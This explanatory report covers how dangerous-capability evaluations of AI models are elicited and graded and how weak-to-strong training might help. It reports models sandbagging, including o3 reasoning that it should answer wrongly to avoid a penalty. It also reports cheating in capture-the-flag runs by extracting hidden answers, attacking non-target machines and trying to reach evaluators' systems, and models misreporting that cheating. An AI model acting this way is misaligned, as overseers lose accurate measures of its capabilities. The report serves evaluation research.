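# Weak-to-strong methods for eliciting full capabilities in dangerous-capability evaluations

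## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and why first scores are too low

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that could lead to severe harm. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the ability of AI agents (models that act over many steps, with tools such as a command line) to carry out long projects unaided. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, as do outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, and METR, an American non-profit that measures how much agents can do on their own.

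Developers use evaluation results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI classed all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk and, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains, adapted its safeguards to each model's abilities. Such decisions depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a task) or extra computation that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. If the evaluator doesn't bring out that performance, the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign a European code of practice for AI must use state-of-the-art elicitation and must match the abilities of the people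 who might misuse the model.

For many tasks, good elicitation takes patience and engineering. It is harder when the evaluator cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, which can happen when a task requires rare expertise or when nobody can safely carry it out. One proposal for such cases is weak-to-strong training, which trains a strong model on the often mistaken labels of a less knowledgeable supervisor. How much this helps evaluators depends on why ordinary scores are too low.

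### Four steps from a test to a risk estimate

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Joshua Clymer treats a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on the score a particular model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

To assess the risk of attacks on company networks, for example, an evaluator first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of successful intrusions a year that the model would make possible. Nobody can measure that before release, so the evaluator builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. Cybersecurity evaluations often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance on the proxy, a step called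 elicitation, and extrapolates from the result to the risk metric. Each step can go wrong, but mistakes in elicitation are hard to notice because a low score from a poor prompt looks just like a low score from a weak model, and the evaluator extrapolates from it in either case.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists several elicitation techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds, which are programs that run the model in a loop and feed the results of its actions back to it. UK AISI cites research estimating that together such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

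Governments and developers ultimately want to know a model's misuse uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to cause harm with the model than with the resources they would otherwise use. A model's score is only one input to that estimate, because a model that answers textbook questions perfectly may add nothing for someone who owns the textbook. But if the score reflects only half of what the model can do, the estimate of uplift will usually be too low.

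### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and the best performance the model could have been brought to give. Write $s(e)$ for the model's score under some elicitation method $e$, $e_0$ for the method the evaluator used, and $E$ for all the methods that count. Then

$$\text{elicitation gap} = \max_{e \in E} s(e) - s(e_0).$$

The evaluator observes only the last term. The size of the gap also depends on what goes into $E$, and here evaluators differ.

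*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses fairly narrow definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. If a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The paper cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although the same models could give better answers when the introduction was different.

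Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition leaves out whatever a user could add by fine-tuning. This omission is serious when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then train it further. METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines are therefore meant to cover the capabilities a model could reach with plausible amounts of further training, prompting and tool-building.

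On either definition, one successful run shows that the model can do the task, but even a hundred failures don't rule out that an untried prompt would have worked. This is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's own evaluation a lower bound on capability, which outsiders with more computation or a better scaffold can exceed. Clymer wants an upper bound. To establish one, the evaluator has to argue separately from the test that nobody relevant to the risk would get much more out of the model.

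Past experience gives some reason to be cautious about first scores. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) observes that researchers have repeatedly brought out abilities that nobody had noticed in a model, sometimes long after its release. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

### How a model that hides nothing still scores low

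The clearest evidence on why first scores are too low comes from transcripts, the logs of everything an agent wrote, did and received in return. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times.

One model, which UK AISI labelled B4, produced transcripts of some 800 messages each in about 30% of cases, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures at cybersecurity, but UK AISI concluded that it could not tell from them what B4 was able to do.

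Giving up was as common as refusing. Three models from the same developer would start a task, then ask for help, give the user instructions or declare the task impossible. In a sample of ten unsolved tasks, 20 to 60% of their messages contained such statements. A model from another developer wrote letters of resignation. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to high. The newest model from each developer rarely refused or quit in that sample, though one of the two still triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts overall. UK AISI did not establish which of these faults a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed, so the study shows how many attempts were wasted but not how much this lowered the scores.

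*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which someone measured how much flaws in an evaluation lowered scores. Adding missing tools frequently raised performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks, made the result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 16% too low. Instructions can also conflict, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add their own. In one case, an instruction about when to abstain from answering conflicted with the scaffold's prompt and reduced accuracy. In the paper's own test case, a simulated airline service desk, errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered scores by nearly 50%. That figure uses a strict measure that requires a model to succeed in all five of five attempts, so one spoiled attempt means failing the whole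 task. A less strict measure would presumably have shown a smaller drop.

A small token budget can also make scores too low. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that reaches the cap fails. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the caps well above the customary level and allowed repeated submissions. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge across many fields, rose by the same amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On both, the gains varied widely between models. A medical benchmark and one of the software benchmarks gained only 0.3 of a point.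 A larger budget does seem to matter in cybersecurity. UK AISI's transcript study had stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 50 million on a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models they tested were still improving at that limit.

A less obvious cause of low scores is that language models learn from human writing and may approach a task as an ordinary person would. Clymer gives the example of a model that must get past a detector reading its internal states. The model may write what a person would say in response to such an odd request instead of working out how to get past the detector. The working habits that suit a model can be very different from ours. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. METR's guidelines describe examples of the same mismatch,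 such as agents doing sums "in their heads" when they could run code, or writing a long program in one go without testing the parts.

### Which failures an evaluator should repair

An evaluator has to repair some of a model's failures, or the score will reflect bugs as well as the model's ability, but repairing every failure would mean doing the task for the model. METR's guidelines therefore sort failures into three classes. The evaluator first works on a practice set of tasks, the dev set, and then reports the score from a separate test set.

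*Spurious* failures have nothing to do with underlying ability, and a small fix that works on one kind of task works on nearly all of them. For example, an agent program might accidentally cut off the end of the task instructions. The evaluator should correct every such failure, even on the test set, by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the run and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success. METR also classes ethical refusals as spurious, reasoning that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them.

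When a model struggles to use information from earlier in a long task, the failure is *real* in METR's sense, because there is no obvious fix and nobody knows whether the model could easily learn to do better. The evaluator should make an honest effort to reduce such failures on the dev set, but any that remain on the test set count in the score.

A *tradeoff* is a failure with an easy fix that would make the agent worse at other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. A prompt telling it to hurry would help on this task but hurt on tasks that need care. METR says evaluators can either patch such failures as if they were spurious, or fix the main ones on the dev set and accept the rest.

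METR suggests that a spurious failure should be one that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct, and that it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is. METR says the whole scheme consists of informed guesses based on experience, not experiments. Spurious and real failures are hardest to tell apart in the cases where the distinction matters most, such as when a model misunderstands a technical concept. The model may lack the knowledge, or may have it but need a better question. Under this scheme, both count as real failures until somebody finds a fix.

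Removing problematic tasks can have a modest effect on a result. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. After METR dropped seven tasks it judged problematic, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes, well inside the original margin of error. METR warned that this procedure tends to bias the estimate upward, because staff had inspected only the failed runs.

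Evaluators need to inspect successes too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it did not consider any of its figures robust. So first scores are not always too low, and evaluators can trust a repair that turns failures into passes only as far as they can check that the model did the task.

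### What changes if the model is not sandbagging

The causes so far are unintentional, but a model can also sandbag, which means it deliberately underperforms, perhaps to appear safer than it is. The rest of this report assumes that the model does not sandbag.

Evaluators who assume that a model is not sandbagging have to justify that assumption. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good result would bring a penalty. To argue that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not sandbagging, METR relied on the match between its results and earlier trends, a reading of the model's written reasoning, and assurances from OpenAI, but still described its evidence as weak.

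Assuming that underperformance is accidental simplifies the evaluator's work, because accidental underperformance isn't aimed at particular tests. A sandbagging model could do well on everything except the test that counts. But a model that gives up too soon, or avoids anything that sounds harmful, will do so on many tasks, including ones that developers can observe and train on. Clymer calls such behaviour "unconcentrated" and uses this idea in an argument about helpful-only models, which are versions without refusal training that developers keep for testing.

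Clymer concluded in 2025 that developers probably did not need to fine-tune a model on each dangerous task, and could prompt a helpful-only version instead, if they could show that it was unlikely to underperform. The developer first lists the plausible ways the model might underperform when prompted, including sandbagging, aversion to harm and imitation of humans. Helpful-only training rewards the model for doing what it is asked across a wide range of tasks, so a bad habit that would affect the evaluation will probably also appear in training, where it can be removed, unless it is narrowly aimed at the evaluation. The developer needs a separate case that such narrow behaviour is unlikely, and ruling out sandbagging removes the main candidate.

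This account of refusals is persuasive on one condition, which Clymer states. The developer has to include some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training, or the model may remain averse to them. The account also gives outside testers a reason to ask for more than the public product. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version described as "railfree".

The argument covers only the model's dispositions, though. Helpful-only training does not fix a broken scoring script or increase a token budget, so the evaluator still needs the repairs that METR describes. The list of bad habits may also be incomplete. Imitation of humans fits the argument less well than refusal does. It is certainly widespread, so it will appear in training, but the training must also penalise it, which requires somebody to notice that there is a better way to do the task.

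### Performance that the trainer cannot recognise

Fine-tuning improves a model only in directions that the training signal favours. According to Clymer, this means that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy demonstrations, needs demonstrators who can perform as well as the model could. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the other usual method Clymer considers, the model learns from grades on its own attempts, so the graders must be able to tell its best work from something worse.

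Training can fail to bring out a model's full ability when graders cannot recognize its best work. Suppose a person relying on a phrasebook grades translations from French. If a competent translation and an excellent one get the same mark, the model has no incentive to produce the excellent one. If the excellent one uses an idiom missing from the phrasebook, the grader may mark it wrong, and the model then learns to avoid its best work. The model has learned from the grades without hiding anything, but an evaluator who sees its scores level off may mistake the grader's limit for the model's.

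It is debatable how soon this becomes a problem in practice. Clymer notes that people can spend a week checking or composing something that an agent produces in five minutes, so the problem may arise only when models are far beyond human level. He also argues that it could arise earlier, because a model that is worse than people overall can still be better at particular things, such as recalling obscure facts from across the internet, and its most effective strategies may be ones no person would think to demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues studied models in which they had deliberately hidden some abilities, and likewise concluded that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations.

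A weak label is a label or grade that is often wrong because its source knows less than the task requires. On some hazardous tasks, an evaluator may have only weak labels.

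## Which hazardous tasks evaluators can grade reliably

Weak-to-strong methods matter only where an evaluator's labels are weak, and evaluators can label many hazardous tasks fairly reliably. For example, they can see whether a model has broken into a test network. A model's suggestion for a new biological threat is much harder to grade, because no one is permitted to test whether it would work and few people know enough to judge it. Most evaluation tasks fall between these two in difficulty of grading, and a task's subject is only a rough guide to where it falls.

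### Where labels come from

Labels take the least effort to produce when questions have known answers. A program compares the model's answers with a key, so an evaluator can mark hundreds of them in minutes, and UK AISI describes this as a common way to assess a model quickly. The labels are only as accurate as the key, which is limited to what its writers already knew. Short answers are also weak evidence of whether the model could complete a whole project.

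Longer answers, such as a plan for an experiment, usually need a judge. An expert can write a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain, and someone less expert can then mark answers against it. Rubrics suit tasks with one accepted solution, because a model that finds a better one may miss half the points on the list. An expert can instead demonstrate the task, which gives the evaluator a standard for comparison and the model something to copy in fine-tuning, but each demonstration may take a specialist days.

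Evaluators can also have another language model do the grading, which costs little. That model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the one it is grading, and it may refuse to help with hazardous subjects. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using Claude agents to check the facts and statistics in a review of biosecurity evaluations. This worked well until nearly every model began refusing because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand. A helpful-only model would presumably have refused less, but it could still have had the same gaps in knowledge.

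The most reliable labels come from tasks in which success has an effect that a program can detect. The program doesn't need a reference solution, so it can credit solutions that no expert would have thought of. Evaluators can also use the same signal as a training reward. OpenAI tried this when it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to find the model's worst-case capability.

A little arithmetic shows what a poor grader does to a score. Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks, and the grader passes a share $\alpha$ of the bad answers and fails a share $\beta$ of the good ones. The measured score will then be, on average,

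$$m = (1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p).$$

If the grader fails a quarter of good answers and passes a tenth of bad ones, a model that succeeds 80% of the time will score 62%, and even a perfect model will score only 75%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the model's true success rate from its score. But to estimate those error rates, the evaluator needs a sample of answers that someone has checked by other means, and such a sample may not exist for the tasks that are hardest to grade.

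Agreement between graders is easier to measure than accuracy but is a poor substitute for it. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 68% of pass-or-fail decisions. If they learned the same mistakes from the same textbook, they will agree more often without being any more accurate. The same problem arises when an evaluator checks a model grader against an expert. UK AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable model graders are, but comparing graders cannot reveal an error they all share.

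### Cybersecurity, where success is visible

Evaluators can grade capture-the-flag exercises almost automatically by checking whether the model submits the correct hidden string. A model is very unlikely to guess the string, so a correct submission means that it either reached the place where the testers put the string or found some way around the exercise.

UK AISI applies the same principle to cyber ranges, which are larger tests where a model has to link many steps into a complete attack on a simulated network. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI also counted the steps completed in each attempt, which gives an evaluator some information even when the model fails. Mythos Preview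 averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a solution as 15.4 hours and \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about \$50. Twelve successes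 in twelve runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the test conditions above roughly 78%, with 95% confidence.

UK AISI had not planted an attack route, so it had no reference solution to compare the attacks with, but it didn't need one. According to UK AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. An expert grading a written plan might have doubted some of those ideas, but UK AISI could see that they worked.

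But the test conditions limit what the result means. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they in effect began where an attacker with a foothold would. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

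A compromised test network is therefore reliable evidence of a narrower ability than attacking a company. The runs did not show whether the models could break in from outside, avoid detection or do lasting damage. UK AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. It still regards the result as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model qualifies for that rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Evaluators still have to judge whether a simulated network without active defenders is hardened enough to count.

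An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. UK AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and it described even the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better labels would not show how much more the models could do, because UK AISI already knew which runs had failed. To learn whether Sol could have done better, UK AISI would need to test it with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

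*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a concrete objective and groups the challenges by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. This may be chance, or human judgments of difficulty may be a weak guide to what is difficult for a model, even in a field where people can grade success precisely.

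### When a model gets the flag by cheating

A program that checks whether a model submitted the correct flag cannot detect how the model obtained it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into UK AISI's own systems.

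All the models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. These figures count attempts, many of which presumably failed. They are minimum estimates because another language model detected the attempts and may have missed some. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

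Cybersecurity evaluators therefore still need some labels based on judgement, but whether a model cheated is an easier question to judge. A reader who could not have found the weakness in a program can often see from a transcript that the model looked up the answer. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. This check can matter a great deal, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

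### Biology and chemistry, where nobody can test the outcome

Evaluators can let a model attack a test network and watch what happens, but biology has no equivalent. Few specialists could judge a biological weapon plan by reading it, and much of what they would have to write down is too dangerous to put in a benchmark. They may also have little time. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological misuse risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November.

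Evaluators rely heavily on questions with known answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test consists of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. The model scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of the result. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they are a better estimate of its knowledge than of the help public users would get.

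This test has reliable labels because it comes with an answer key. If an evaluator had used a typical expert's answers instead, the expert baseline implies that nearly four in five would have been wrong by the test's own scoring, and a model that knew the right answers would have lost marks for them. Experts may be better at checking an answer than at producing one, and several working together should do better than one alone. Even so, a PhD-level expert could be a weak supervisor for this model.

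Some biological work happens entirely on a computer, and evaluators can grade much of it automatically. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from scientific papers. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the tool. SecureBio also tests whether agents can evade the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The same version scored 69.8% on this test, slightly less than the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. Screening software either flags an order or lets it through, so evaluators can get a strong signal on this task, though it does not measure what a person could do in a laboratory afterwards.

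### What harmless substitutes leave out

Evaluators test a model's ability at laboratory work and scientific invention by replacing the dangerous task with a harmless one that seems to need the same skills. OpenAI used several such proxies for GPT-6.2, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. Because the labels come from real experiments, they are about as reliable as labels in biology get, but 21 are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model predicted 15 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%.

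In another test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is. A program can measure how accurate the predictions are on results the model has not seen. OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately, which is much harder to judge because experts who agree on how accurate a method is might still disagree about whether anyone had thought of it before.

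The proxy closest to physical work came from Sequitur Research, which had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out a simulated laboratory project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which many attackers would not have, and using harmless organisms left out any difficulties specific to dangerous ones. A simulator also reproduces only the mishaps its designers thought to include. OpenAI wrote of this test, "We do not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift, so an evaluator could grade every step correctly and still not know how much concern the result warrants.

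In most fields, researchers can check a proxy by comparing it with the real outcome. A university, for example, can find out whether its entrance exam predicts students' grades. Biosecurity evaluators can't make that comparison because nobody will carry out an attack to check, so they have to argue that the skills they test are similar enough to those an attack would require. Laboratory trials with people can test part of that argument. Turner's review is mainly about the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

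In chemistry, too, a question about a reaction can have a known answer, but nobody can test a plan for a chemical weapon by carrying it out. OpenAI rates biological and chemical capabilities together, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes both sets of evaluations it lists for the High and Critical levels as biological. A joint rating could hide differences between a model's strengths in the two fields.

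### The judgement of two experts

OpenAI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on dangerous ideas directly. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive information about existing and new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They worked in a secure setting and shared the details with nobody outside the group. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats.

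This is about as weak as a label gets in these evaluations, even though the graders were exceptionally well qualified. There were only two graders, no one is allowed to test the ideas they rejected, and other experts cannot check the verdict because the findings are secret. An idea is also harder to grade when it is new. In Zero Energy, the evaluator could see whether the models' unfamiliar attacks worked, but an expert can only judge whether an unfamiliar biological idea seems plausible. The experts may have been right about this model, but the exercise could not have revealed a good idea they overlooked.

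The exercise also did not try to elicit the model's best performance. OpenAI told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. This is a sensible way to find out what such an attacker would get. A weak rating could reflect the model's ability, the prompts or the graders, which are difficult to separate.

This uncertainty affects the most serious decisions. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. The AI writer Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model's results fell slightly on tests for the High level and rose slightly on tests for the Critical level. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical but is not confident. SecureBio also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability. When tests are small and proxies are distant, an evaluator would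 struggle to tell whether a change of a few points came from the model or from the measurement.

Weak-to-strong training could help only where the model may know the answer and the grader may not, as when judging new ideas. A harmless proxy may have good labels and still be a poor guide to the dangerous task, and no method of training on labels will fix that. The table separates these two problems.

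| Domain and task | Signal | Main source of error | Are weak labels the bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: flags and test networks | A program or the evaluator sees that the attack worked | Cheating, small budgets, missing defenders | No |
| Biology and chemistry: knowledge questions | Answer key | Narrow coverage, shortcuts | Not if the key is sound |
| Biology: computational work | Comparison with published or measured results | Distance from laboratory work | Rarely |
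| Biology: simulated laboratory work | Progress with harmless organisms | Realism of the simulation, no agreed threshold | Partly; the proxy is the larger problem |
| Biology and chemistry: new threats | Judgement of a few experts | Experts may misjudge ideas that nobody can test | Yes |

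## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

The two experts who judged GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas for new biological threats may have known less about some of those ideas than the model did. An evaluator could still train the model on the experts' verdicts and hope that it learns to judge ideas better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of training can work in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the experts. Their research at OpenAI was on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they did not study dangerous capabilities.

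### The procedure

The researchers need a task with known answers so that they can check how well the method worked, but they keep those answers from the model they are trying to elicit. For a set of yes-or-no science questions, the steps are:

1. Train the weak supervisor. The researchers split the questions in half and fine-tune a small model on the first half, using the correct answers.
2. Label new data. The small model answers the second half. Its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels. On the language tasks these were probabilities, so a label of 0.9 meant that the small model was fairly sure of a yes.
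3. Train the strong student. The researchers fine-tune a much larger model on the weak labels. It never sees a correct one.
4. Train the strong ceiling. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, for comparison.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. A student that only copied its supervisor would get the same score as the supervisor on test questions. Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where the student does better.

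"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" treats the strong ceiling as everything the large model knows about the task, but this is a convention. Other elicitation methods might raise the score further, so the ceiling can be below the model's best performance.

### Why an evaluator cannot compute the recovered gap

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

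A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 and the student 75. If the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If the ceiling is 95, it is 15/35, or about 0.43.

An evaluator who has only weak labels can't train the strong model on correct labels to measure its ceiling, and so can't tell whether the model could score 5 points higher or 20. The evaluator most needs to know this shortfall, because it is the part of the elicitation gap that better labels would close.

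Calculating the other two scores also requires correct answers. Grading the student against the weak labels instead can be badly misleading. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the student and supervisor in the example make their mistakes independently. They will agree when both are right (45% of the time) or both are wrong (10%), so the student will score 55%. A student that got every question right would score 60%, while one that copied every weak label, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

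With trusted answers to 100 questions, the evaluator could estimate the student's accuracy to within about 8 points, but still wouldn't know the ceiling unless they could also train the model well on very few labels.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The differences between the three kinds of task that Burns and colleagues tried are still instructive, but the exact figures are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

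The first was a collection of 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and review sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, PGR was above 0.2, and for the largest students it was often above 0.5. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

In the chess puzzles, a model received the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. An evaluator who trains a model on weak labels therefore can't assume that it will do at least as well as it would have with a plain prompt.

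The results were worst for reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Reward modeling is also the closest of the three kinds of task to grading a plan or an idea, since the model has to judge the quality of a long piece of text. The method did best on short questions with clear answers, where evaluators need it less because they can often write a reliable answer key.

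Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels for many tasks. Some of the success on language tasks may therefore have come from the relevant abilities being easy to elicit, and a good prompt might have done nearly as well.

### Letting the student disagree

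Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for repeating its supervisor's mistakes. To reduce this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss. For a question $x$, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of a yes, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts relative to the weak label.

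The formula is equivalent to training on a single target that mixes the weak label with the student's rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student can keep its answer. The researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which presumably gave the student time to learn from the labels what the task was. If the student is confidently wrong, the mixed target reinforces its mistake.

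The confidence loss helped most when the gap between the models was largest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

This method would be difficult to apply to hazardous tasks. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, which let them set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as a yes. This adjustment made little difference for most pairs of models, though it helped a lot in a few settings. An evaluator doesn't know what share of a model's threat ideas would work, and the share could be tiny. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating it from the weak labels when the classes are unbalanced, but if the experts are too sceptical, the estimate will be too low. A more basic obstacle is that the method as they built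 it needs a short list of possible answers, which a written plan doesn't have.

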